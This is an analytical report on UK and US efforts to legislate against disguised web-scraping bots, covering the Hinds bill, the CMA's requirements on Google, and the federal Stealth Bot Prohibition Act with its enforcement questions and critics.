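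One of Hochul's November vetoes blocked another AI disclosure bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that it had passed almost unanimously, so the crawler bill's 60 to 1 vote does little to protect it from a veto. Hochul objected to the warning bill's "one-size-fits-all approach" and thought it might violate free-speech protections, partly because it covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. The crawler bill raises a different speech question because it would require software to identify itself to websites, not to show the public a notice.

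## Britain's bot transparency bill and the October 2026 appeal to the prime minister

More than a year before New York's legislature passed its crawler bill, the House of Lords, Britain's unelected second chamber, voted for much stronger amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill about data sharing, digital identity and data protection. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed the amendments in January 2025.

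### The 2025 amendments

Kidron's clauses would have required ministers to make regulations for companies that operate web crawlers or large AI models. Each company would have had to publish the names of its crawlers, the legal entity responsible for each one, what each was for, and who else received the data. It would also have had to give copyright owners a contact. Under the clause about recipients, a scraping vendor that sold newspaper articles to an AI company would have had to name its customer. New York's bill barely addresses such sales.

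The regulations would also have banned mixed-use crawlers in Britain by requiring separate crawlers for separate functions, such as search and AI training. They would have let publishers block one of these crawlers without becoming harder to find in search results. Another clause would have applied British copyright law to AI models with links to the country, even if they were trained abroad.

Peers approved the amendments on 28 January by 145 votes to 126. Britain's News Media Association then urged the House of Commons to keep them, arguing that they would make existing copyright law enforceable. A Commons committee with a government majority removed the clauses in March while examining the bill.

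Kidron then proposed a shorter amendment, mainly about telling copyright owners which of their works AI developers had used. The Lords backed it by 272 to 125 on 12 May, and the Commons rejected it by 297 to 168 two days later. The two chambers sent the bill back and forth for another month. Peers defeated the government for the last time on 4 June, by 221 to 116, and gave way the following week, as the Lords nearly always does.

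Ministers refused mainly because they were already consulting on copyright and AI, and because they wanted to settle transparency, licensing and the rights of AI developers together instead of legislating on one of them first. In May the Commons also gave the formal reason that the amendment would cost public money, which by convention is enough to reject a change made by the Lords.

The argument about timing was reasonable for the copyright clause but weaker for the crawler clause. The consultation had proposed letting AI companies train on published work unless the owner opted out, and owners would have needed the names of crawlers to refuse them. If the government had instead required a licence for all training, owners would have needed the same names to know whom to charge.

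The dispute produced one concession, a requirement in the final Act that the government report within nine months on copyright and AI, including how developers gain access to copyright works, for example through web crawlers. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes what followed in its article *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*. In January 2026 two cabinet ministers, Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy, told a parliamentary committee that nobody had yet found a "workable" way to show copyright owners what AI companies had trained on and let the owners opt out. The government published its reports in March and decided against any immediate change to copyright law on AI training. It promised to gather more evidence, study other countries' rules, support industry-led standards and keep licensing under review, but it would not commit to a timetable.

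Publishers therefore had little prospect of a new copyright law when Parliament began its next session that spring. A bill that dealt only with bots was a much smaller request to make of ministers than a copyright law.

### What the Hinds bill would require

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP and former minister who sits on the Commons' Culture, Media and Sport Committee, presented the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill in June 2026. He was drafting it with the News Media Association. Two law firms, Pinsent Masons and Wiggin (in *Automated Bots*), noted that Parliament had not published the bill's text, and there is no sign that it has since. Nearly everything known about the bill comes from its sponsors' statements and its long title, the formal description that limits what a bill may contain.

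The long title of the UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) covers "the registration of operators of specified automated online software". It also covers duties on those operators "with regard to the functions of that software", including when the software accesses material that other people have published online.

Registration sets the bill apart from the American proposals, which rely on what a bot discloses when it visits. A register could make such disclosures easier to check. If a bot called ExampleBot fetched a story from the Manchester Evening News, the newspaper could look up the name and find the company responsible, a contact address and perhaps a list of permitted purposes. If the register also held the operator's IP addresses or the public key for verifying its signed requests, the newspaper could tell the real ExampleBot from an impostor.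 The register would also link the signature to a company, not just a domain.

A disguised bot would have no entry in the register, but the register could still help when a publisher learns from an AI product's answers that a company has the publisher's articles. If the company had never registered, the publisher or a regulator could establish at least one breach without proving which visit was the company's.

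Nobody has said who would keep the register, what registration would cost or what would happen to an operator that ignored it. Britain has a precedent for large-scale registration. Most organisations that process personal data must pay a fee to the Information Commissioner, who publishes a register of more than a million of them. But most of those organisations have some presence in Britain, while a register of bots would have to attract operators from all over the world.

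The word "specified" may be just as important, because it suggests that the bill, or regulations under it, would list the kinds of software covered. Ministers could then leave out archives, security scanners and tools that generate link previews. NetChoice complained that New York's definition would cover all three. But ministers would also be making the most important decision in the law, which is what software it covers, and AI companies would lobby them for exemptions.

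In the News Media Association's launch statement, carried by InPublishing, the sponsors describe the bill's main duty: operators of bots that "systematically access and copy content from UK websites" would have to declare who they are and why they are doing it. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026), which describes the bill as of October, adds that operators would have to say how to contact them, and gives search indexing and AI training as examples of purposes.

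Unlike New York's bill, Britain's would protect every kind of website. The association mentions online retailers and cultural institutions as well as newspapers. This wider coverage gives the bill more potential supporters and means bot operators wouldn't have to work out which sites count as news. The association doesn't explain what makes a website British. Possible tests include a .uk address, a server in the country or an owner based there, but these would produce different results for a site such as the Guardian's American edition.

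The bill's drafters would also have to clarify how it treats retrieval bots. ChatGPT-User, for example, fetches pages one at a time as people ask questions, and an operator could argue that this is not "systematic". The association clearly wants the bill to cover such bots, since it blames chatbots that pull content from websites in real time for significant falls in publishers' traffic.

The sponsors have stressed the bill's limits. According to a press release that Wiggin quotes, it would not regulate AI models, decide how software may use data or change copyright law. Hinds has said it "isn't heavy-handed regulation". These assurances may well be aimed at ministers who had just declined to reopen the copyright question. The government could support the bill without taking a side on whether AI companies should pay for training data, but it prefers industry-led standards, which is an argument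 for leaving bot identification to voluntary schemes.

Duties "with regard to the functions of that software" might include using separate crawlers for search and AI, which was part of what Kidron wanted. The sponsors haven't proposed this. They say the bill imposes little burden, but this requirement would add to it and give Google strong reasons to fight the bill.

Publishers hope to use the disclosures to charge for access. Tobitt reported in June that some had begun adding contracts that allow copying only for search to their websites' terms. They planned to invoice AI companies for each article a bot took for any other purpose, which they hoped would be quicker than a copyright case. If bots had to state their purpose, publishers would know whether to send an invoice.

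### How a Private Members' Bill becomes law

The Hinds bill is a ballot bill, a type of Private Members' Bill, meaning that its sponsor is not a minister. Early in each session, MPs enter a ballot, and the 20 whose names are drawn can each introduce a bill with priority for debating time. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Ballot Bill)* states that ballot bills "have the best chance of becoming law" of any Private Members' Bills.

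Their chances are still poor. A bill's first reading is a formality without debate. At the second reading, MPs debate the general idea and can then vote to let the bill continue. The Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for Private Members' Bills, from 9.30am to 2.30pm, and the first bill on the day's list often uses most of that time. If opponents are still talking at 2.30pm, the bill makes no progress. To force a vote before then, the sponsor needs at least 100 MPs to support ending the debate, on a day when most members are in their constituencies.

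When time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills. Each can then pass second reading, but a single MP can stop it by calling "Object". Westminster Brief's *business without debate* describes a Friday in July 2025 when MPs objected to one bill after another, and each sponsor had to name a later date. The Climate and Nature Bill was put off for more than ten months, to 29 May 2026.

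A government has no such trouble with its own bills, because it controls most of the Commons' time and usually has a majority. Every government bill since 1986 has passed second reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. In the session that began in 2024, only one Private Members' Bill had become law by April 2026, though another 17 had reached their second chamber, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. More became law in some earlier sessions, including 24 in 2022–23, nearly all with the government's help.

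The Hinds bill especially needs that help because of its register. If a public body has to spend money on keeping a register, the Commons must first pass a "money resolution", which only a minister can propose. Ministers can therefore hold up the bill by doing nothing, even if MPs like it. A version without a register would be cheaper and might avoid this problem, but it would lose the bill's most distinctive feature.

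Wiggin and Pinsent Masons both judged that the bill's prospects depended on the government. Pinsent Masons asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether it supported the bill and reported no answer. In June, Tobitt thought the bill was unlikely to pass without government support but could help shape other legislation. Private Members' Bills have done so before, when governments unwilling to give them parliamentary time put similar clauses into their own bills.

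### The letter to Andy Burnham

The publishers turned to the prime minister in October. Leaders of eight national newspapers signed a letter asking Andy Burnham to support legislation against deceptive bots, together with others from the news and technology industries. Tobitt published the news on 16 October, the day set for the bill's second reading, and listed the newspapers' signatories:

| Newspaper | Signatory |
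|---|---|
| The Guardian | Anna Bateson, chief executive of Guardian Media Group |
| The Daily Telegraph | Chris Evans, editor |
| The Times and The Sunday Times | Chris Longcroft, publisher |
| The Daily Mail | Danny Groom, chief executive |
| The Sun | Dominic Carter, publisher |
| The Daily and Sunday Express | Geoff Maynard, editor in chief |
| The Financial Times | Jon Slade, chief executive |
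| The Daily Record | Neil McIntosh, editor |

These newspapers agree on little else. The Guardian is on the left and the Mail, the Sun and the Telegraph are on the right, so a Labour prime minister could not easily dismiss the letter as the work of his usual critics. Fewer companies than titles were behind it, because the Times and the Sun share an owner, as do the Express and the Record.

The signatories complained that debate about AI "fixates on distant, existential risks" while "this harm is already here". They wrote that unidentifiable bots were taking valuable content, adding to businesses' costs and weakening the market for trusted information. They linked this to democracy, arguing that the country depends on professional journalism for reliable knowledge. They said the case for transparency was clear and that only "a decision to act" was missing.

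The complaint about costs is the easiest to support, because a site pays to serve a bot whatever the bot does with the page. For the argument about journalism to hold, bots would have to identify themselves, publishers would have to block some of them, AI companies would have to decide that licences were worth buying, and the owners would have to spend the money on reporting. The bill deals directly with the first of these conditions.

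PoliticsHome's *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026), an opinion article published in August, had put the campaign's case more vividly. It asks readers to imagine unmarked vans arriving at a warehouse every day, with drivers who break in, take everything on the shelves and sell it around the world. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a website still has its articles after a bot has copied them. It also suggests a stronger remedy than Hinds's bill, which would make bots identify their operators but leave publishers to block them.

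Burnham could have given the Hinds bill parliamentary time and told his MPs to support it or, as Tobitt pointed out, introduced a similar bill of his own. A government bill would have been far more likely to pass, and civil servants could have worked out the details of registration. There is no sign of a public reply to the letter.

### What happened on 16 October

UK Parliament had listed the Hinds bill's second reading for 16 October since the summer, and its calendar entry, *Private Members' Bills*, confirms that the Commons planned to sit for such bills from 9.30 that morning. It is hard to establish what happened to the bill. InPublishing's running list of news items, *Industry regulation*, includes one from 21 October headlined "UK joins US push to unmask AI 'Stealth Bots'". In the summary, InPublishing states only that the bill "was scheduled" for its second reading the previous Friday.

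The bill probably did not pass its second reading. That would have been the British campaign's biggest achievement, and the News Media Association would surely have announced it. InPublishing's list runs to 20 November and has several later items about the association's other campaigns, but none about this bill. The bill could have stalled in several ordinary ways. MPs may not have reached it, someone may have objected, or Hinds may have postponed it. The Commons also can't give a bill a second reading until the sponsor has published its text.

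None of these would have ended the bill's chances of becoming law. A sponsor can name another Friday and try again until the session ends, when any Private Members' Bill that has not become law lapses. No new date seems to have been reported by early December. The headline about the UK joining an American push was premature, at least as a description of the government, which had not said it supported the bill.

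### Lawyers' doubts and the sponsors' answers

Two lawyers at Pinsent Masons welcomed the idea of the bill but doubted it would achieve much alone. Cerys Wyn Davies said better information about scraping would help publishers, AI developers and the government, which had promised to gather evidence. But she thought the effects of scraping would continue until Britain and other countries clarified their copyright law and supported workable licensing.

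This is a fair criticism of the publishers' larger hopes. The exception in British law for copying works for data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed articles cannot rely on it. But most large developers train their models elsewhere, and British copyright law generally applies only to copying in Britain. A newspaper could learn from a bot's declaration that an American company was collecting training text and still have no strong claim in a British court. Kidron's clause on foreign training would have dealt with this, but the Hinds bill deliberately avoids the issue. The sponsors answer that a publisher that knows whose bot is visiting can block it or negotiate without a copyright ruling.

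Gill Dennis, Wyn Davies's colleague, was more concerned about enforcement, since finding a bot's real operator and pursuing it abroad would remain slow and expensive. She warned that without shared technical standards and cooperation, the burden of compliance could fall on publishers. Although the law's duties fall on operators, somebody still has to notice that a visitor is disguised, keep the logs and bring the evidence to a regulator, and a local newspaper has no staff for this. A British licensing body's new detection service might take over some of the work.

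The sponsors point out that many search engines and AI companies already identify their bots, so the bill would place little burden on them. Its main targets, they say, are the operators that don't. Whether the bill would change those operators' behavior depends on penalties and enforcement powers that the sponsors have not described.

British technology groups do not seem to have attacked the bill in public, perhaps because nobody has seen its text. Some of the American objections would apply to it, and registration would make one of them more serious. Civil society groups that opposed New York's bill were worried about its effect on investigators who crawl websites anonymously. Under a registration rule, a reporter might have to enter a bot in a public list before starting, and any company could check that list for newspapers. An exemption for journalism and research would solve this, and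 publishers have reason to want one because their reporters also use such tools.

### The competition authority's requirements on Google

While the Hinds bill waited, British publishers had already made some progress through the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator. A 2024 Act lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and lasting power in a digital market. The CMA can then impose rules of conduct on that company and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google for general search, where Google handles more than 90% of British queries. The decision covered the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not its separate Gemini assistant.

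On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed requirements on Google over publishers' content, which TollBit describes as the CMA's first use of its new powers over Google's search business. Google must give publishers working controls over how its AI answers use their content, and explain in plain language what it does with that content. It must also credit publishers clearly, with a link to the source, and supply detailed figures on how people engage with their work inside AI features.

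The last requirement could be valuable in negotiations. Until now, only Google has known how many people read an AI answer based on a particular story. A newspaper that learns from the figures that its reporting supports millions of answers but brings in few readers would have a much better idea of what to ask for.

Kidron's amendments would have made Google run a separate crawler for AI, but the CMA did not require this. Publishers still have to trust Google to respect their choices, though they have more reason to now that a regulator can demand evidence and impose a fine.

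The CMA can use these powers only against a company it can name, because it has to investigate the company, show that it has market power, consult on each requirement and then monitor compliance. Google has offices in London, a crawler that identifies itself and too much business in Britain to leave. With an anonymous scraper, the CMA would not know whom to investigate. Even a scraping vendor that advertised its services would be too small, since the Act applies only to companies with a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. Both thresholds are far above TollBit's estimate of what an AI company would spend on scraped pages.

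The Hinds bill, by contrast, is aimed at operators that hide their identity. It would change little for Googlebot, which already identifies itself. As under New York's bill, Google could keep using one crawler for both search and AI. Publishers therefore need the CMA's requirements to deal with Google's AI answers, and something like the bill to deal with unknown companies reselling their articles.

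A dispute with Meta soon showed that publishers would still need the CMA even if bots identified themselves. InPublishing reports that in October Meta introduced new business terms with a scraping clause that apparently gave it rights over content on the websites of businesses that use its services. The News Media Association called this a "shameless landgrab attempt", and the World Association of News Publishers asked Meta to suspend the clause for its members before 30 October. The CMA had opened an investigation into the terms by the start of November. Meta had published the clause under its own name, so a duty to disclose would not have helped the publishers.

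## The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in Congress, July to December 2026

The bill before Congress would go further than New York's because it would apply throughout the United States and protect every kind of website. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Gus Bilirakis, another Florida Republican. The House sent the bill, H.R. 9915, to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (U.S. Congress, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, 2026).

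The bill prohibits two kinds of conduct by bots that don't disclose their identity and purpose. A bot that does neither could stay anonymous without breaking the law. Supporters usually summarise the bill more broadly, as a rule that bots must identify themselves. The Office of Rep. Laurel Lee, for example, announced that it "requires automated web crawlers to accurately identify themselves".

### The two prohibitions

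Lee's office published the text as a draft dated 17 July (U.S. Congress, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, 2026). Stan's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) summarizes the introduced bill, and the summary matches the draft on both prohibitions, the definition of a stealth bot, the size of the penalty and the starting date.

One prohibition, called the burden clause here, forbids using a stealth bot in a manner "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden the technical or commercial operation" of a website, regardless of intent. The other, the disguise clause, forbids intentionally making a bot appear to be a human user "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service", even if this causes no harm.

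How much the burden clause prohibits depends heavily on the word "commercial". TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026) stresses the word and argues that the bill is about the business harm of having content taken and resold. If courts agreed, a scraper that put almost no load on a server could still violate the clause by depriving the publisher of readers or a licence fee. Most undeclared AI scrapers would then be illegal. A defendant would answer that the clause is about how a bot visits a site, and that a lost licence fee results from what someone does with the copy afterwards.

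The draft also refers to harm to "a website", not to the website the bot visited. That wording could matter for scrapers that copy a newspaper's text from Google's results pages. The FTC might argue that such a scraper burdened the newspaper's business without reaching its server.

### What counts as a bot

The draft's definition of a bot is almost the same as New York's definition of a crawler. It covers any software that accesses a website, automated or not, and, like New York's, lists "client" and "user agent" as examples.

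A stealth bot is one that visits a site "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". A bot must disclose its identity with a valid and accurate user-agent string, and its purpose by stating any proposed use of the page's content, such as search indexing, AI training or answering users' questions. It can do this when it requests access, in any format the site's operator can read.

Under this definition, even a subscriber's copy of Chrome would be a stealth bot, because it doesn't disclose to the newspaper why the subscriber wants the article. The subscriber would be safe only because reading an article doesn't normally burden a website. A publisher could still complain that a browser with an ad blocker burdens its commercial operation, though a court would surely look for a way to reject the complaint.

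The disclosure of purpose would be easier to comply with than New York's, because it covers only proposed uses and not every possible one.

The draft's identification requirement is weaker than that of New York's bill, which would require the user-agent string to name the company behind the software. The federal draft mentions only the identity of the bot, so "ExampleBot/0.1" might be enough, even if publishers couldn't tell who ran it. A court could decide that a bot's identity includes its operator, as the supporters surely intend. Otherwise, a publisher could block the bot by name but wouldn't know which company to bill.

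### Five cases

Applying the draft to five kinds of bot gives these results:

| Bot | Stealth bot? | Burden clause | Disguise clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training crawler that gives its name and purpose | No | No breach, however heavy the crawl | No breach |
| A small search engine's bot that gives no name and fetches a few pages a day | Yes | Probably no breach | No breach |
| A scraper that poses as Chrome to supply an AI product | Yes | Breach if a burden is likely | Breach |
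| A university archive that copies whole sites without naming itself | Yes | Breach if the crawl is likely to strain a site | Probably no breach |
| A person's AI agent that sends an ordinary Chrome string | Probably | Usually no breach | Possible breach |

A training crawler that identifies itself could ignore robots.txt and slow a newspaper's site to a halt without violating the bill. The newspaper would have to block it, as it can now. This supports one of the EFF's main criticisms of stealth crawler laws. The EFF argued in July that overaggressive crawling makes servers fail, and that identifying the crawlers doesn't reduce the load.

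The small search engine's bot shows how far the bill's text falls short of the slogan. Its operator never identifies it to anyone, yet the bot does no harm and has nothing to do with generative AI. TollBit argues that a bot is "not compliant" if it gives its name but doesn't say how it uses the content. Such a bot meets the bill's definition of a stealth bot, but its operator would be liable under only one of the two prohibitions.

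The disguise clause is well suited to the publishers' main target, scrapers that pose as Chrome, but less suited to the companies that buy the scraped pages. The burden clause applies to anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes its deployment, which should include an AI company that orders pages from a scraping vendor. The disguise clause lacks that wording and applies to the person who misrepresents the bot, so an AI company could argue that the vendor chose the disguise. A vendor that also served retailers and market researchers could argue that it didn't know the pages were for an AI product. The gap may be important because Human Security concluded that AI companies mostly outsource this scraping.

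The burden clause could apply to the university archive, because copying a whole site means requesting thousands of old pages that are expensive to serve. The federal government might not be able to act against the archive, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally has no authority over nonprofit organisations and the draft gives it only the jurisdiction it has under its founding statute. State attorneys general have no such limit. The disguise clause would be relevant if the archive posed as a human reader and planned to supply text for AI training.

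The draft is hardest to apply to AI agents. It lists them as bots, and its disguise clause doesn't require harm, so an agent that books a restaurant table might violate the clause. According to the Office of Rep. Gus Bilirakis' *Bilirakis, Lee, and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), the ban concerns bots that impersonate people "while collecting data". That limit would exclude most bookings, but it isn't in the draft.

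The agent's maker could answer that it sends Chrome's user-agent string because it is using Chrome, not to deceive anyone. A signed header like the one ChatGPT's agent sends might also count as disclosure, because the draft treats the user-agent string as only one way for a bot to identify itself. It is also unclear whether the user or the maker would be liable. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who accessed the site, but it was interpreting a different law.

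### Enforcement

Publishers could not sue under the bill. TollBit contrasts this with New York, but New York's legislature removed the private right of action there in May. The federal bill also lacks New York's pre-lawsuit subpoena. A publisher would have to persuade the FTC or a state attorney general to investigate.

The FTC could ask a federal court for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $53,000 for each violation, a maximum that would rise with inflation. The maximum under the FTC's own statute was almost the same in 2025, at $53,088. A judge could set a much smaller penalty, although AdExchanger reports that each violation "would incur a $53,000 fine".

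The draft doesn't define a violation. The operator of a disguised scraper that fetched 10,000 articles over ten days could owe at most $53,000 if the whole operation counted as one violation, or $530 million if each fetch did. The FTC's statute treats each day of a continuing breach of a rule as a separate violation, and a court that borrowed this approach would set the limit at $530,000.

A 1981 case suggests that courts may count a large number of violations but impose a small penalty for each. A federal appeals court agreed that each of nearly 18 million letters Reader's Digest had sent in breach of an FTC order was a separate violation. The company paid $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter.

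How violations are counted would largely decide whether the bill deterred anyone. TollBit found that scraping vendors charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, and at that top price a $53,000 penalty would equal the charge for about 2.4 million pages. A vendor could treat a single penalty of that size as a business expense, but not a penalty for every page.

State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, after notifying the FTC, unless the federal government already had a case against the same defendant over the same violation. The draft expressly allows only the FTC to seek civil penalties, although Foushee has described the states as pursuing them. The states would instead seek injunctions, damages, restitution and similar relief. This could be better for publishers, because damages that a state won for its residents could go to a newspaper based there, whereas civil penalties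 go to the government.

The draft also bars the FTC from writing regulations under it, so the agency couldn't choose a standard format for stating a bot's purpose, exempt archives or settle what counts as one violation. Courts would have to decide such questions case by case. The restriction may reassure legislators who distrust regulators, but the drafters don't seem to have thought it through, because the provisions on the states repeatedly refer to regulations under the bill.

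The draft bill would preserve every right and remedy in other federal and state laws, although TollBit presents it as one national standard "instead of fifty different ones". An operator would also have to comply with New York's rules if the governor signed them. This suits publishers, who would keep their copyright and contract claims as well, but it gives AI companies little reason to support the bill, since it would add a federal duty without relieving them of state ones.

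If the bill passed, it would take effect after 180 days, and the authorities would have six years from a violation to sue.

### The publishers' campaign

The bill's definition of a bot is very close to New York's, probably because the News/Media Alliance wrote the bill and also helped to draft New York's. Trade associations often write bills for members of Congress to introduce. The Alliance also uses the sponsors' broad summary of the bill. Its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*, a campaign page for publishers, lists the two prohibitions accurately but tells publishers to ask for a law that requires bots "to disclose their identity and purpose".

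Lee's announcement named 13 supporters. They include the New York Times and Newsmax, which rarely agree on politics, as well as News Corp, Hearst Magazines and Vox Media. Three of the supporters are linked by ownership, which makes the list a little less broad than it looks. Advance Local and Condé Nast have the same owner, which is also a large shareholder in Reddit. Reddit has its own reasons to want the bill, because it sells access to its posts and has sued companies that scraped them.

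*Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026) also lists ASCRL, a licensing group for photographers and illustrators, and the AI developer Bria as supporters. Vered Horesh of Bria said the company was "asking for that rule to apply to us". Bria trains its image generators on licensed pictures, so the rule would be a small burden for it and possibly a large one for its competitors. Bria's support still shows that the AI industry isn't united on the issue.

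The campaign's largest event was a trip to Washington at the end of September. Guaglione (2026) reported it on Tuesday 29 September in *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*. The publishers had dinner together on Monday the 28th, went to Capitol Hill on Tuesday, and attended a day of sessions with members of Congress on Wednesday the 30th. Rijo, also writing on the 29th, put the trip in the previous week, but Guaglione's day-by-day account is more reliable.

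More than 300 publishers joined the trip, including Roger Lynch of Condé Nast, Debi Chirichella of Hearst Magazines and Mike Reed of USA Today Co. Smaller papers such as the Santa Fe New Mexican also sent executives. The Alliance makes the trip every year. *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, said the 2026 group was about twice the size of the previous one. Coffey added that the 2025 meetings had helped inspire the bill.

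In Washington, the publishers sometimes argued for much more than the bill would give them. Reed told Guaglione that publishers deserve "attribution, control, and fair compensation", but the bill would help them only with control. The publishers also said that bots make up more than 60% of internet traffic. Abu-Fadel traces that statistic to Cloudflare, whose highest figures cover only requests for HTML.

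The Alliance also wrote an opinion article, "Stop the Bad Bots to Save the News", and encouraged its member newspapers to print it under Coffey's name or turn it into their own editorial. San Saba News' *Stop the Bad Bots*, one local paper's version, says the bill "doesn't ban bots outright, but forces them to identify themselves". Newspapers are entitled to argue for their own interests, but readers of an editorial based on the Alliance's text might not realise that a lobbying group had supplied it.

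On 18 November Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a bill with the same name in the Senate. Wicker's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described it as a response to the "illegal and deceptive use of internet bots" that threatens intellectual property. No federal statute yet specifically outlaws bots disguising themselves. The same day, according to the News/Media Alliance, 131 organisations sent a letter thanking the two senators and urging their colleagues to co-sponsor the bill. The signatories came from dozens of states and countries and included publishers and technology companies.

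### Who opposes the bill

Coffey told AdExchanger that the bill was "on its face unobjectionable". The EFF disagrees, and its staff members Daly and Noble argued on 23 November, five days after the Senate bill appeared, that the bill misses bad bots and hurts everyone else. Bailey and Vartanian had already publicly opposed the House bill.

By early December, no major AI company, technology trade association or library group appears to have published a statement against the federal bill. NetChoice and the civil society groups that wrote to New York's governor objected to New York's bill. The companies may see no need to fight a federal bill that hasn't advanced, and few would want to defend disguised bots in public. Many of the objections below therefore come from the debate over New York's bill, or from an older debate about bots on social media.

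Critics sometimes accept the supporters' broad summary of the bill too. Daly and Noble write of "unmasking all bots", which the House draft wouldn't do. An argument against requiring every bot to identify itself applies only partly to a bill that lets harmless bots stay anonymous.

### Free speech and anonymity

The original version of California's 2018 bot bill would have required every bot that communicated with people online to disclose that it was a bot. EFF (2018) objected that the rule would compel speech, which the First Amendment allows only in limited circumstances, and that the state could hardly enforce it without exposing the anonymous people behind the bots. California then narrowed the bill to bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote, a change the EFF welcomed. *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, an essay published by the Knight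 First Amendment Institute, argued against weakening free-speech protection to allow broader labelling laws, even if some bots went unlabelled as a result.

The compelled-speech argument is weaker for scrapers than for social media bots. A social media bot often publishes its owner's opinions, and a label changes how readers receive them. A scraper publishes nothing when it fetches a page, and its user-agent string is a technical message to a server. The disguise clause also resembles a fraud law more than a labelling rule, because it covers only intentional misrepresentation.

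Critics have a better argument about gathering information. In Sandvig v. Sessions, a federal judge found in 2018 that the First Amendment plausibly protected researchers who wanted to scrape websites and create false profiles to test the sites for discrimination. The EFF cites similar work by journalists, including The Markup's investigation of Amazon and one in which ProPublica used a tool that imitated an ordinary customer to show that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products. Unlike New York's bill, the federal bill would protect Amazon's site.

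Both investigations would probably still have been legal under the House draft, since a modest number of requests wouldn't burden Amazon and neither project supplied an AI product. A reporter who does the same work today and uses a chatbot to analyse the pages faces a greater risk, because the reporter would be disguising a bot "for use in connection with" generative AI. The disguise clause might then apply even if the site suffered no harm. The clause might also apply to a researcher who tests a company's chatbot with a script that poses as a customer. Congress could solve both problems by exempting journalism and research, or by limiting the clause to bots that collect content for AI products.

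The draft protects anonymity more than New York's bill does, because it has no subpoena provision and might let a reporter use a bot whose name doesn't reveal the newsroom. That wouldn't help an investigation like ProPublica's. The reporters needed Amazon to believe that a customer was visiting, because a site can show a different page to a bot that identifies itself.

### The breadth of the definition

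TollBit supports the bill but acknowledges that it defines a bot "about as widely as it can be". NetChoice's complaint that New York's definition is too broad applies equally to the federal draft, which has no exemptions for archives or security scanners.

TollBit replies that compliance is easy, since a bot can identify itself with far less effort than scrapers now spend on hiding. A bot can give its name with one line of code, but stating its purpose is harder because no standard format exists. Disclosure can also prevent security scanners from detecting fraud, because criminals who run fake banking sites often show a harmless page to scanners they recognize.

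Such a scanner could even violate the burden clause. If it reports a fake bank's website and the site goes offline, its visit has impaired the "commercial operation of a website", and the draft doesn't limit its protection to lawful websites. No sensible prosecutor would bring the case, but security companies and archives would have to rely on prosecutors' good sense because the FTC couldn't write them an exemption.

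Supporters can fairly answer that the two prohibitions already do much of what an exemption would. Most link previews and small research projects make too few requests to burden a site, and they don't impersonate human visitors to supply an AI product. The organisations most at risk are those that crawl heavily for good reasons, but an archive, for example, can usually name itself in its user-agent string without difficulty.

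### Shutting out rivals and researchers

The EFF fears that disclosure laws would let publishers block lawful access to public pages, since a site that can recognise every bot can also refuse the ones it finds inconvenient. It says sites already block researchers and journalists who criticise them. Its example is Facebook, which closed the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation and demanded that they withdraw published work.

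Publishers see this choice as the point of the bill. The disagreement is about whether making a page public should also mean letting anyone's software read it.

Whether a site should be free to refuse a bot may reasonably depend on the site. If one newspaper refuses a researcher's bot, the researcher can usually study other newspapers, but if Facebook refuses, nobody else has the data. A large shop could also use disclosure to keep out a price-comparison service. The bill treats all these sites alike and does not limit whom they may refuse.

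New AI companies could suffer in a similar way. Publishers admit Googlebot because it brings them readers, but they have little reason to admit an unknown company's bot. Under the draft, a conventional search engine that a site had blocked could still send an undeclared bot if its visits were light. An AI search company in the same position would violate the disguise clause if it disguised its bot as a reader. It would need a licence, which an established company can afford more easily. A disclosure law could therefore make AI search less competitive, although publishers can answer that a newcomer has no right to their articles.

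### Operators who hide or work abroad

The bill may be hardest to enforce against the operators that publishers complain about most. Coffey told AdExchanger that many of the bots come from Russia and China, though she gave no figures, and residential proxies make any such count unreliable. The article in the San Saba News blames "malicious foreign actors" who hijack devices in people's homes. Anyone who does that is already committing a crime, so the threat of a civil penalty would add little deterrence. Experience with spam also suggests that American courts can order foreign operators to pay much more easily than they can collect the money.

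Coffey hopes that steep penalties will still deter scrapers if websites and the authorities keep watch. Abu-Fadel reports that David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers concerned with AI licensing, more modestly expects licences to become more attractive if evasion becomes more costly or risky. This could work even if no foreign operator is punished, provided that the scrapers' customers include companies with offices and money in the United States, because those companies' lawyers would advise against buying pages from a vendor that disguises its bots.

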